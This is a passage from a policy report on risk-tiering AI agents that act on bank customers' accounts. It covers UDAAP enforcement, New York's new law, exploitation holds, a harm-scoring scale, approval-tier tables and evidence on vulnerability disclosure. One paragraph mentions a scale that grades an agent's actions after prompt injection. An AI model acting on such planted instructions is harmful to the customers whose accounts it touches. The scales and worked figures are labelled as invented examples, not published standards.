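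### How the policy on abusiveness changed

Unlike abusiveness, unfairness and deception had decades of FTC cases behind them when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. In *Enforcing the Post-Financial Crisis Ban on Abusive Conduct*, Rohit Chopra, who directed the CFPB from 2021 to 2025, describes the ban as a response to predatory mortgage lending, meant to cover conduct that might not be unfair or deceptive. How far it extends beyond the other two tests has been in dispute since the Act passed, and the CFPB's policy has changed with its leadership.

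In January 2020, under a Trump-appointed director, the CFPB issued a policy statement that narrowed its use of the term "abusive". The agency said it would generally challenge conduct as abusive only if the harm to consumers outweighed the benefits. It would also avoid adding an abusiveness claim to an unfairness or deception claim based on the same facts, and would generally not seek fines from firms that had tried in good faith to comply. The agency rescinded the statement in March 2021, after the change of president, and went back to applying the statute's wording without these limits.

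Chopra's CFPB issued its own statement in April 2023. It summarised past enforcement and explained how the agency planned to analyse each part of the definition of abusive conduct, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB defines illegal abusive acts in proposed guidance* (2023). The agency came closest there to recognising harm without financial loss, taking the position that it did not have to prove substantial injury and that consumers' interests include non-monetary ones such as privacy and reputation.

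In June 2023 the CFPB also published a report on chatbots in consumer finance, warning about wrong answers and about customers stuck in loops, unable to reach a person. The report is now mostly of historical interest because it created no rules and dealt with tools that answered questions.

The CFPB withdrew the 2023 statement in May 2025. Its *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* counts nearly 70 guidance documents that the agency withdrew that year. A bank that based its policies on the 2023 statement no longer has the agency's explanation of "abusive", but the statutory definition is unchanged and still requires neither injury nor a weighing of benefits.

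That could change. In January 2026 the agency was considering a rule to define abusiveness, according to Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026). Its delayed regulatory agenda for autumn 2025, published in July 2026, listed possible action to clarify all three terms, with a first step expected in November, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). Parts of the agenda were already out of date when it was published. Congress may also act. The House Financial Services Committee's *Consumer Financial Protection Accountability and Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill dated 31 August, has a section on "undefined descriptions" of abusive acts.

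### Who enforces the ban in late 2026

The CFPB is doing far less than it used to. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this on 1 December 2026 in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Since the CFPB changed its priorities in 2025 and 2026, it has started one new enforcement case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in earlier years. It has dropped 57% of its existing cases and closed 83% of the examinations under way. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026.

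Examinations are also rarer. *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (Hosie, Johnson and Yarows, 2026) cites a media report that the agency expected to conduct fewer than 70 in 2026, all virtual. It averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024. An event may not be a full examination, so the true fall could be smaller than those figures suggest, but it is clearly large.

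The CFPB's direction is unsettled. Its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, became acting director in August (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). In September a Senate committee advanced Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). The same month a federal judge ruled that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt the agency's funding was unlawful. Two other judges had issued similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

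The CFPB has pledged to crack down on discriminatory "debanking", in which banks close or refuse accounts for reasons such as a customer's politics or religion. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* points out that a crackdown may exceed the agency's authority and conflict with its promise to avoid novel legal theories. Even so, a bank that lets an AI agent close or restrict accounts should be able to explain each decision.

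A practice can still be unlawful when the CFPB is doing little enforcement. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the agency generally has three years to sue after it discovers a violation, so a future director could bring a case over what an AI agent did in 2026.

Bank regulators also enforce the ban. The CFPB has primary responsibility for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, while smaller banks answer mainly to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC (2024) instructs its examiners on both the Dodd-Frank ban and section 5 of the FTC Act, an older provision that bans unfair and deceptive practices but not abusive ones. GAO's figures cover only the CFPB, so they don't show whether a small bank's own examiners have become less active.

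States can also enforce the federal ban. A state attorney general may sue a state-chartered bank under the Dodd-Frank ban itself, but may enforce only the CFPB's rules under the Act against a national bank, which holds a federal charter. The CFPB has never written a general rule on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In 2022 it issued an interpretation of states' powers, which it rescinded on 15 May 2025, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. The rescission did not remove those powers, because they come from the statute.

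GAO found that the CFPB has withdrawn from joint enforcement with states and plans to focus less on firms in states that have and use "ample authority" of their own. The CFPB has not defined "ample authority" or named the firms. Wolak (2026) reports in *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* that states are expanding their enforcement. It is doubtful that they can replace the work of a national agency, since their budgets and laws vary a great deal.

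### New York's new law

New York has made the largest recent change to state law on these practices. Its governor signed the FAIR Business Practices Act on 19 December 2025 (Cubita and Turetsky, 2026, *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act*), and it took effect on 17 February 2026. The state previously banned only deceptive practices. The act also bans unfair and abusive ones, with definitions very close to the federal ones (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026, *Businesses Beware*). Only a handful of other states, including California and Nevada, ban abusive practices.

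The federal definition of "unfair" refers to injury to "consumers", while New York's refers to injury to "a person". A bank that treats a single customer badly could therefore find it harder to argue in New York that the mistake was too isolated to count, though courts have yet to settle what the new terms mean.

In New York, only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive practices. Customers can still sue over deceptive ones and recover their actual losses or $50, whichever is greater, so someone misled into paying a wrongful $25 fee could recover $50. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each violation, and more if it was wilful. If an agent misled 2,000 customers about that fee, they would lose $50,000 in total, but the penalty could reach $10 million if a court counted each customer as a separate violation, which it might not. The bank would have a defence if it was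 subject to federal law and had complied with it.

The attorney general's examples of unfair or abusive conduct include debt collectors taking an older person's Social Security benefits and refusing to return them. A bank whose agent automatically uses incoming benefits to repay an overdraft should probably have someone review that practice. A New York State Senate bill, S8811, proposes amendments to the Act, so its details could still change.

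### Why the US has no equivalent of a vulnerable customer

The US ban has no counterpart to the FCA's characteristics of vulnerability. Its tests depend on what the firm did and the position that left the consumer in. A high-earning lawyer and a recently widowed man are in the same position if an agent gives both the same wrong answer about a fee and neither could have known better.

The consumer's circumstances still matter at several points. The definition of "abusive" refers to a consumer's inability to protect her interests, which could describe someone with dementia but could equally describe a healthy customer whose bank gives her no way to reverse an agent's action. Under the deception test, examiners presume that an omission is material if the bank knew or should have known that the customer needed the information. A note in her record could help show that the bank knew, but it would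 be evidence only about that particular omission and would not give her a protected status.

A bank that set approval tiers using only the US tests would look first at whether the agent might mislead people, whether they could avoid the result and how many the error might reach. It would not need vulnerability flags to do this. A bank working from the Consumer Duty would also have to consider who the customer is. The US approach avoids the problem of inaccurate flags, but it may overlook an action that is harmless to most customers and serious for a few, such as the change of statement format.

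### Payment holds for older customers

US law does consider a customer's age or disability in one area, which is suspected financial exploitation. Many states let a bank delay a payment if it suspects that someone is exploiting an older or disabled customer, for example a carer who has persuaded the customer to send her his savings. These laws are separate from the UDAAP ban and are the closest US equivalent to a rule that gives certain customers' transactions extra review.

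Chapter 280 of the Texas Finance Code is a fairly typical state law on financial exploitation. It covers people aged 65 or over and adults with certain disabilities. A bank employee who has cause to believe that someone is exploiting such a customer must tell the bank, which assesses the case and reports it to the state's protective services agency. Once it has reported, the bank may hold a related transaction for up to 10 business days, and may extend the hold by up to 30 more if an investigating agency asks. The bank must impose a hold if the protective services agency or the police request one.

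Brokerage firms have a national rule on temporary holds, Rule 2165 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's self-regulator. It allows holds for customers aged 65 or over, and for younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. Banks have no equivalent national rule. The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects banks and trained staff from liability when they report suspected exploitation in good faith and with reasonable care, but it does not authorise them to delay a payment.

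Being 67 is not enough to justify a hold under any of these rules. The firm also needs a reason to suspect exploitation, such as a new payee and a sudden series of large transfers. The combination is narrower than a vulnerability flag, and it gives the reviewer something specific to investigate. (Fair-lending law separately limits how lenders may use age.)

An agent could look for such patterns across far more accounts than staff could, but there are risks in letting it impose holds itself. Under the Texas law, the process starts with an employee's suspicion, and the bank can hold a payment only after making a report. If an agent froze a transfer on its own, with no report, the law probably wouldn't protect the bank. A hold of 10 business days could also make the customer miss a rent payment.

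## How to score customer harm beside monetary value

A bank can keep its money limit and add a harm score, which rates how badly a wrong or ill-timed action could hurt the customer, regardless of how much money it moves. The approval tier then depends on both the amount and the harm score.

No conduct rule requires a harm score, but advisers and banks describe controls that would need something like one. Manchanda and Lovegrove, in *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, tell firms to define foreseeable harm, including harm from the technology itself, and to support the definition with metrics. JPMorganChase, in comments published on the Financial Stability Board's website, lists escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions among its practices for governing agents. A bank has to rank actions by risk before it can set these boundaries.

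### A procedure in six steps

A bank could work through these steps before its agent touches a customer's account:

1. List every action the agent can take.
2. Describe the worst credible error for each action.
3. Rate the harm that error would do to the customer, from 0 to 4.
4. Rate the money the action moves, also from 0 to 4.
5. Combine the two ratings.
6. Assign the action to an approval tier.

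In an interview for *Agentic AI in Banking* (Vorster, 2026), Rachael Hadaway, a vice president at the analytics company FICO, advised banks to start with an inventory of the decisions they make. She said many organisations rush towards the technology without one. Each entry should be narrow enough to have one obvious worst error. "Update a customer record" is too broad, because it covers both correcting a postcode and removing a relative's power of attorney.

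The word "credible" in the second step excludes freak accidents but not rare events. Even a routine task like an address change can lead to serious harm. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Compensation for distress or inconvenience* describes an insurer whose error revealed a customer's new address to her abusive ex-husband, who then tracked down her and her son. A bank has little reason to rule out an error that another firm has already made. The best places for a bank to look for worst errors are probably its own complaint files and the Ombudsman's published cases.

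Some actions can harm a customer either when taken by mistake or when not taken when needed. For a card block, the bank should rate both the harm from blocking a card by mistake and the harm from leaving a stolen card active.

### A harm scale from 0 to 4

The scale in this table is an illustration created for this report. No regulator or bank has published it, and a bank using it would need to adapt the wording to its own customers.

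| Score | Loss relative to means | Access to money or essentials | Distress | Time to detection | Difficulty of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No interruption | None | Immediate | The bank fixes it without the customer's help |
| 1 | She absorbs it without changing her spending | A short interruption, with another way to pay | Irritation that passes within a day | The same day | One call or message |
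| 2 | She cuts back for the rest of the month | Several hours with no way to pay | Worry for several days | Within a few weeks | Several calls over several days |
| 3 | She misses a bill or an essential purchase | A day or more without food, heating, travel or medicine she needs | Worry or upset for weeks | Within several months | Weeks of effort, or help from another firm |
| 4 | She cannot pay for her home, or takes on debt she cannot repay | A week or more without essentials | Lasting damage to health, or danger to her safety | Possibly never | Nobody can fully undo it |

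The score in the loss column depends on how large the loss is relative to the money the customer has. A £50 loss might rate 1 for a customer with £3,000 to spare and 3 for a customer with £12 left until payday.

To get the harm score, the bank starts with the highest of the ratings for loss, access and distress. If that score is at least 1 and either detection or repair rates 3 or 4, the bank adds one level, up to the maximum of 4, because slow detection and difficult repair make harm last longer. If the starting score is 0, there is no harm to prolong, so the bank adds nothing. For example, if an agent misspells a customer's middle name and nobody ever notices, the error rates 4 for detection but has done no harm, so its harm score stays at 0.

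### How published scales compare

The closest published match is the set of bands that the Financial Ombudsman Service uses when it awards money for distress or inconvenience:

| Award | Typical impact of the mistake |
|---|---|
| An apology, or less than £100 | A small one-off error or short delay that the firm puts right quickly |
| £100 to £300 | Repeated small errors or one larger mistake, with effects for days or weeks |
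| Over £300, up to about £750 | Considerable distress or significant disruption, usually for weeks or months |
| Over £750, up to about £1,500 | Substantial distress or serious disruption, often for many months |
| Over £1,500, up to about £5,000 | Sustained distress or severe disruption, typically for more than a year |
| Over £5,000 | The most extreme impact |

A severe short-term impact can also justify a higher band. The examples for £100 to £300 include a customer whose bank closed her account instead of her twin sister's. The case of the insurer that revealed a customer's address is in the band up to £5,000.

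The Ombudsman looks at how a mistake affected the particular customer. In one example, a firm sends a woman's bank statement to the wrong address, and a neighbour picks it up and tells her, without having opened it. In another, a relative opens the misdirected letter and tells the family about the customer's finances, which starts a dispute. The second customer would probably receive more compensation, although the mistake was the same. The Ombudsman also says mistakes could affect vulnerable customers more severely, and it is likely to consider a higher award for them, particularly if the firm knew their circumstances.

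The Pensions Ombudsman, which handles complaints about pension schemes, has used an even simpler scale. Anthony Collins' *Pensions Ombudsman introduces fixed awards for non-financial injustice* lists five categories: nominal (no award), significant (£500), serious (£1,000), severe (£2,000) and exceptional (more than £2,000). So an official body has found five levels workable for non-financial harm. But both ombudsmen judge mistakes after they happen, when they can ask the customer about them.

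The health service also grades harm after the event. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff to record the actual impact on the patient and not to speculate about worse harm that did not occur. If a patient gets the wrong medicine with no ill effect, staff record no harm. A bank that sets approval tiers has to rate the harm that could credibly happen instead, because otherwise any task whose past errors happened to end well would look safe to automate.

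The NHS guidance supports keeping distress in its own column. Its harm grades used to combine physical and psychological harm in one measure, until feedback from staff, patients and families led NHS England to separate them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives another reason in *Adding structure to AI Harm*: harm with a material effect is easier to detect than harm without one, so the data on it are more consistent. A bank that scores harm from its own records will therefore tend to rate distress too low, because those records cover lost money but rarely distress.

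Scales written for AI agents are less useful here. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades what an agent does after an attacker plants instructions in something it reads. The seven levels depend on whether the agent can reverse its action, whether the effect reaches another party, and whether the action gives somebody new access. This is a sensible way to rank security failures, but it would put these three actions at the same level, the one for reversible actions that affect only the current user: the £5,000 transfer between a customer's own accounts (action A), the card block after a £400 benefit payment (action B) and the switch to app-only statements for a customer who needs large print (action C).

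*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes an impact score from 1 to 10 for the largest potential "financial or operational harm". Its reference points mostly describe what the agent can access. Looking up information scores 1, while direct write access to a trading or credit-decision system, without human confirmation, scores 10. An agent that only looked up fees would score 1 even if its wrong answers cost thousands of customers $25 each.

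Scales for society-wide risk are far too coarse for scoring harm to a bank's customers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, a "severe" financial loss is between $100 million and $10 billion. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* is closer to the scale a bank needs. It rates single incidents from negligible to catastrophic and includes psychological harm among its 13 categories, but it does not capture harm that builds up across many events.

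The 0 to 4 scale has the same gap because it rates harm to only one customer. The bank should separately record how many customers one error could affect before anyone notices.

### Scores for actions A, B and C

The money rating uses the bands from the simple money table: 0 if no money moves, 1 for less than £100, 2 for £100 to £999.99, 3 for £1,000 to £2,499.99 and 4 for £2,500 or more.

| Action | Worst credible error | Harm | Money |
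|---|---|---|---|
| A: £5,000 between a customer's own accounts | The agent moves the wrong amount. She has plenty left, notices the same day and asks the bank to move it back | 1 | 4 |
| B: block on a customer's only card after £400 in benefits arrives | Nobody has stolen the card, and he cannot buy food until the next day | 3 | 0 |
| C: app-only statements for a customer who needs large print | She misses payments she never made and has to cut back. Neither she nor the bank may ever connect this with the change | 3 | 0 |

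Action C starts at 2 because of the loss and gains a level because nobody may detect the error.

These scores depend on the customer as well as the action. If the transfer empties the current account the day before a mortgage payment, A rises to 3. If the man in B has two other cards with money available, B falls to 1. If the customer in C reads everything on her phone and asked for the change, C is 0.

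A fourth action to score is the address error that reveals a customer's new home to an abusive former partner. It moves no money but rates 4 for harm, because it puts her in danger and the bank can't undo the disclosure.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a combined score of 0 or 1 lets the agent act freely, 2 puts the action in a sample for staff to check later, 3 delays it, and 4 requires approval in advance. If only money is scored, the tiers are the same as in the simple money table.

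**A weighted sum** multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With half the weight on each, action A gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3, a delay. Actions B and C get 1.5, which rounds up to 2, a sample. The address error gets exactly 2, so staff will review it only if it falls in next week's sample. Its zero for money keeps the total low, even though a change to the customer's records could hardly harm her more.

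Giving harm more weight fixes this only by making money almost irrelevant. If harm has weight *w*, an action that moves no money can score at most 4*w*. The address error scores 3 at a weight of 75% and needs at least 87.5% to round up to 4. At 87.5%, even the largest payment adds only half a point.

The sum also treats ranks as if they were quantities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) includes this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems with such methods. A harm score of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and a harm score of 3 is not necessarily equivalent to a money score of 3.

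**Taking the higher score** avoids the arithmetic and the hidden harm. The address error gets 4 and needs approval, while B and C get 3. *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (Radack, 2006) describes a similar rule. US federal agencies rate a computer system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one "high" rating makes the whole system high-impact. MIT FutureTech likewise told the experts in a survey to use the highest severity when several types of harm were possible.

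But this rule can never relax a money limit. Action A has a money score of 4, so it needs approval however harmless it is. A bank that adds harm scores in this way keeps every review it already had and adds more. The extra reviews add to salary costs, and people who see too many approval requests start to click "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. A reviewer with a hundred harmless transfers in the queue is more likely to approve the address change without checking it.

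**A two-way table** lets the bank choose a tier for each combination of harm and money. This one is also invented:

| Harm score | Less than £100 | £100 to £2,499.99 | £2,500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Act freely | Act freely | Sample |
| 2 | Sample | Sample | Delay |
| 3 | Delay | Delay | Approval |
| 4 | Approval | Approval | Approval |

Here are the results of all three methods:

| Action | Weighted sum, half each | Higher score | Two-way table |
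|---|---|---|---|
| A: own-account transfer | Delay | Approval | Sample |
| B: card block | Sample | Delay | Delay |
| C: app-only statements | Sample | Delay | Delay |
| Address error | Sample | Approval | Approval |

Only the two-way table requires approval for the address error but not for A. Exempting A is reasonable partly because ordinary software can confirm before the money moves that both accounts belong to the same customer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists this kind of independent check as one of five properties that determine how far a firm may automate an action.

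Money still has its own axis because the harm score may be wrong. If the bank underrates an action's harm, the top money column limits how much the bank and the customer can lose before a person reviews it. A large loss also raises the harm score, so it is partly counted twice, but the bank can see this in the table and adjust the cell.

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical risk matrices, which combine frequency with severity, can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten, and can give identical ratings to very different risks. A table that combines harm with money can also group very different risks together. In the table above, £2,500 and £250,000 fall in the same column, so a bank whose agent could send £250,000 would want another column.

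In the interview with Vorster, Hadaway recommends a different grid, with reversibility on one axis and customer or financial impact on the other. An agent can often take low-impact actions that are easy to reverse, while people should handle those that are hard to reverse and have a significant impact. She contrasts a wrong fraud decline, which a bank can correct within minutes, with a wrong account closure, which takes weeks to undo. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes reversibility the most important of its five properties, and Mills also says human approval should reflect whether an action can be reversed.

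Reversibility matters, but it isn't enough to assess action C. The bank can restore paper statements in seconds, so C looks safe on Hadaway's grid, but someone first has to tell the bank that they need restoring. The harm scale therefore rates detection separately from repair.

Action B exposes a fault in the table. A harm score of 3 delays the action, and a delayed block is useless against a thief. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* handles this by comparing the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the decision can't wait that long, a person can't approve each action beforehand. For B, the bank could let the agent block the card at once and have a person check every block within, say, 15 minutes. An approval tier therefore has to specify when the review happens as well as how strict it is.

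### When a review is worth its cost

The harm score and the money score both leave out how often the agent makes mistakes, so an action it always gets right can score the same as one it gets wrong a tenth of the time. To decide whether a review is worthwhile, a bank can estimate the expected harm, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm that error would cause the customer.

The gain from one review is:

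chance of an error × cost of the error × share of errors that reviewers catch − cost of the review

In this invented example, 2% of card blocks are wrong and each wrong block costs the customer £150, counting distress as well as money, so the expected harm is £3 per block. If 0.5% of own-account transfers are wrong and each mistake costs the customer £5, mostly in inconvenience, the expected harm is 2.5 pence per transfer. A five-minute review costs £2.50 if the reviewer costs £30 an hour.

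| | Card block | Own-account transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per action | £3.00 | £0.025 |
| Cost of a review | £2.50 | £2.50 |
| Gain if reviewers catch every error | £0.50 | −£2.475 |
| Gain if reviewers catch half the errors | −£1.00 | −£2.4875 |

Even with perfect reviewers, the expected harm from the £5,000 transfer would have to be 100 times larger to justify the cost of reviewing it. A money limit still sends the transfer to a person and lets the block go ahead without review.

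Reviewing the block pays only if reviewers catch enough harm to cover the cost of the review. At a catch rate of one half, a £2.50 review prevents £1.50 of harm. To break even, reviewers would have to catch about 83% of the £3 of harm (£2.50 ÷ £3), which is difficult with five minutes per review and a queue waiting. If the bank can cut the review to two minutes, it costs £1 and pays at any catch rate above a third, but faster reviewers may also catch less.

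The formula leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. Of every 100 blocks in this example, 98 are right. If reviewers wrongly lift 1% of those, and each one lets a thief spend £400, the expected loss is 0.98 × 0.01 × £400, or £3.92 per review. That is more than the £3 of harm the review could prevent even if it caught every wrong block, so careless review of actions that protect the customer can do more harm than no review.

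A bank can sort most actions into tiers with the 0 to 4 scores alone. This calculation is useful for actions near the edge of a tier, or for a review that takes a lot of staff time.

### Three objections to scoring

Any scoring method can make guesses look more precise than they are. Suppose the bank arrived at the £3 figure knowing only that between 1% and 4% of blocks are wrong and that each wrong block costs the customer between £50 and £400. Expected harm could then be anywhere from 50 pence to £16, which may be below or above the £2.50 cost of a review. The 0 to 4 score is no more reliable. Cox warns that two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk, and the rule that adds a level for slow detection is crude arithmetic on ranks.

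Written descriptions for each level help people score consistently, which makes the scores easier to audit but not necessarily right. When Owiredu-Ashley gave three AI models the written scale and a plain account of what an agent had done, their ratings agreed closely across 188 cases, at 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But all three rated chains of increasingly serious actions by the worst single step and missed the escalation. Similarly, two bank employees could both give app-only statements a score of 1 because neither had thought of a customer with poor eyesight.

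It is more useful to calculate the catch rate at which the decision would change. A manager who does not know whether reviewers catch 60% or 90% of wrong blocks then knows that the answer matters, because the decision changes at 83%. She also knows that no plausible catch rate would justify reviewing the transfer.

Krisper would replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. That avoids arithmetic on ranks, but it makes the next objection harder to answer, because a fully quantitative method requires putting a monetary value on distress.

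The Financial Ombudsman Service already puts a monetary value on distress, and its bands give a bank somewhere to start, although many people find it distasteful or meaningless to put £150 on a day of not being able to buy food. The £150 for a wrong block is in the same band as the wrongly closed account. The Ombudsman does not value a customer's lost time at her hourly wage, because everyone's time is equally precious whatever they earn. A bank that priced inconvenience by income would send a lawyer's card block for human review before a cleaner's, although the cleaner is more likely to go without essentials.

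The awards are a poor measure of harm in other ways. They are meant to be fair compensation for people who complained, and the Ombudsman awards nothing for the ordinary nuisances of life, so an annoyance that affects 10,000 customers might lead to no awards at all. Customers also wouldn't necessarily accept the harm in exchange for the award. Few people would take £5,000 to let an abusive ex-husband learn their address. The bank should use the bands to compare errors, and should not treat harm as acceptable just because it could afford the compensation.

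The most serious objection comes from the Consumer Duty, which tells firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and has no formula that excuses harm when preventing it costs more. The US test for unfairness, by contrast, weighs injury against benefits. A bank would have a weak defence if it told the FCA that it knew 2% of its blocks were wrong and left people without food, but that its reviewers were only 50% accurate.

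The calculation doesn't support that defence anyway. It shows that a five-minute human review is a bad way to prevent wrong blocks, so the bank should look for a better one. If a text that lets the customer lift a mistaken block costs 5 pence and prevents half the harm, it matches the mediocre reviewers at a fiftieth of the cost. The bank could also improve the agent so that it makes fewer wrong blocks.

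A bank should forbid some actions outright rather than score them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a system that first refuses dangerous actions by rule, then permits low-risk ones by rule, and sends the rest to a person. A bank could similarly forbid its agent to disclose a customer's address to anyone, whatever the expected harm.

The bank also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the review while the customer suffers the harm. A manager under pressure to cut costs therefore has a reason to estimate the harm from a wrong block at £100 instead of £150. At £100 the expected harm is £2, and the review is no longer worth its cost even if reviewers make no mistakes. Someone other than the agent's owner should set the inputs, and the bank should record why it chose them.

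### Customer circumstances without a flag

A bank can take a customer's circumstances into account without having marked her as vulnerable. Much of what makes an error worse is already visible in the account. Before it acts, the agent can check:

- the balance that the action would leave, and the bills due before the next income arrives
- whether the customer has another card or account with money in it
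- when she last used the app, if the action depends on her using it
- the format in which she now receives statements.

Each action type has a default score and a few conditions that raise it. A card block might start at 1 and rise to 3 if the bank can see no other way for the customer to pay. An own-account transfer might start at 1 and rise to 3 if it would leave too little for a mortgage payment due the next day. Software can apply these conditions instantly, and an auditor can check them as easily as a money limit.

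They also make reviews better value. The £150 cost of a wrong block was an average. Suppose a wrong block costs £75 for the 80% of customers who have another way to pay, and £450 for the 20% who have low balances and only one card. The average is still £150, but at the same 2% error rate, expected harm is £1.50 for a customer in the first group and £9 for a customer in the second.

For 1,000 blocks, with reviewers who catch half the errors:

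| | Cost of reviews | Harm prevented | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every block | £2,500 | £1,500 | −£1,000 |
| Review only customers with low balances and one card | £500 | £900 | £400 |

Using the same mediocre reviewers is now worthwhile because the bank no longer assigns them to customers who have another way to pay. For customers with low balances and only one card, review breaks even at a catch rate of about 28% instead of 83%.

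Account data can mislead. A student with £12 in this account may have £4,000 at another bank. A mistaken score of 3 then takes up a few minutes of staff time and may cause some delay, which is usually tolerable. A score that is too low is worse. For example, a man with £60,000 in savings and early dementia looks safe by every test on the list.

The score for Action C depends heavily on whether the bank happens to know that the customer has trouble reading small print. If she already gets large-print statements, the agent can see that setting and raise the score before it switches her to the app. If she reads ordinary statements with a magnifying glass, her account shows no sign of the difficulty, and the bank will know only if she has told it or it has guessed.

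## How vulnerability flags are made and how often they are wrong

When a bank learns that a customer has trouble reading small print, it usually records this with a vulnerability flag, a marker that she has, or may have, a characteristic of vulnerability. In its vulnerability guidance, FG21/1, the FCA asks firms for systems that let staff note a customer's needs and find them later. The guidance doesn't prescribe flags, so each bank decides what its flags look like and when to remove them.

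### How many customers are vulnerable

The best estimate of how many people are vulnerable comes from the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), which found that 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, down from 52% in 2022. The FCA picked addresses at random and conducted 17,950 interviews between February and June 2024. It works out who is vulnerable from answers to questions such as how confident people feel about managing money, so nobody had to call themselves vulnerable.

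| Driver of vulnerability | Share of UK adults, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Low financial or emotional resilience | 26% |
| A negative life event in the last 12 months | 20% |
| Low capability, such as poor digital skills | 17% |
| Poor health, or cancer, multiple sclerosis or HIV | 9% |

These add up to more than 49% because 37% of vulnerable adults have characteristics under two or more drivers.

The true share could be higher, because the survey leaves out some characteristics, including domestic abuse and poor literacy, and the FCA thinks it under-represents people with severe illnesses and people who don't use the internet. But the definition is broad enough to include someone who lost a job ten months ago and has since found a better one. Half is a fair estimate of the share of customers at greater risk of harm, but it is probably too high for the share who need their bank to do something differently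 today.

### What customers tell their banks

Customers are the most direct source of flags. For the FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024), the agency Critical Research surveyed 1,500 adults in March and April 2024. Of the roughly 1,000 with characteristics of vulnerability, 417 had at some point told a financial provider about their circumstances or needs. The agency relied mostly on online panels, with quotas and weights to match the population, a weaker method than random sampling. It interviewed some people face to face because they were offline or had conditions that made going online difficult.

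The FCA published the result as "4 in 10" in March 2025 and kept that figure when it last updated the page in December. It also reports that only 19% felt their provider had encouraged them to disclose. Professional Adviser reported that identification was still among the areas for improvement in the FCA's July 2026 review.

Most people who had disclosed a vulnerability were fairly positive about the response. In the FCA's research, 74% agreed that the provider had asked the right questions, 58% said it had made changes and 57% felt that it cared. If 4 in 10 vulnerable customers disclosed and 58% of them saw a change, that is about 23% of all vulnerable customers. Some of the others may not have needed one.

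The agency also held 20 longer interviews, which give a better idea of why people stay silent. A woman with a heart condition thought it had nothing to do with financial firms. Another interviewee felt the stigma around schizophrenia was too great to discuss the condition fully with anyone. A man with a gambling addiction thought his bank would stop him gambling if he told it, which wasn't how he wanted to deal with the addiction. Others didn't trust their provider to help. People tended to speak up when they could see a direct benefit. One man told his lender about his redundancy because he wanted to discuss repayments.

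People with mental health problems seem especially reluctant to tell financial firms about them. *Disclosure environments* (Fitch, Holloway and D'Arcy, 2022), a guide from two charities, reports that only 14% had done so. The figure comes from national polling, according to *Just 14% disclose mental health problems to their financial services firm* (Jones, 2022). The guide also reports that 28% believed telling a firm would make no difference, 18% felt embarrassed and 12% thought the firm wouldn't believe them.

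*Sharing is caring* (Collard, Evans and Fitch, 2018), a University of Bristol report, put the share of people with mental health problems who had told their bank much higher, at 44%. But the people surveyed were 244 members of a mental health charity's research panel, who had already volunteered to discuss their condition, so the 14% is the better guide to an ordinary customer base.

In Fitch and colleagues' interviews, the most common reason for not disclosing a vulnerability was fear of losing credit or services. Others could not face a phone call, which was often the only way to disclose, or worried about where the information would end up. One person wondered whether the firm would suddenly stop their card from working. That fear sounds more plausible at a bank whose AI agent can read flags and block cards than it may have in 2022.

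Customers who disclose are therefore not a random sample of vulnerable customers. A bank will probably flag a larger share of customers who have been made redundant than of customers with schizophrenia, and it can't assume that the vulnerable customers it has missed resemble those it has flagged.

### What staff notice and what other firms pass on

Staff sometimes learn about a need without asking. In one FCA case study, a customer told her bank that a call had dropped because her hearing aid failed. The bank started emailing her a summary after each call, and she was pleased that she did not have to ask for it. The UK Regulators Network's *Tips for identifying consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2020) tells firms to look for such signs of difficulty or distress and not to rely on disclosure alone.

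How well staff do this is harder to establish. Of the firms that answered the FCA's survey, 88% reported full or strong action to train front-line staff to recognise vulnerability. But the firms were rating themselves, and the FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* explains that the survey was voluntary.

Flags can also come from outside the bank. Collard and colleagues describe three ways for firms to share them:

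- One company passes the information to another. Energy companies do this with the Priority Services Register, which lists customers who need extra help.
- The customer, or someone with power of attorney, joins a third-party register that firms can search. The Vulnerability Registration Service works this way.
- A company reports what it has learned to a shared database, much as lenders report debts to a credit reference agency.

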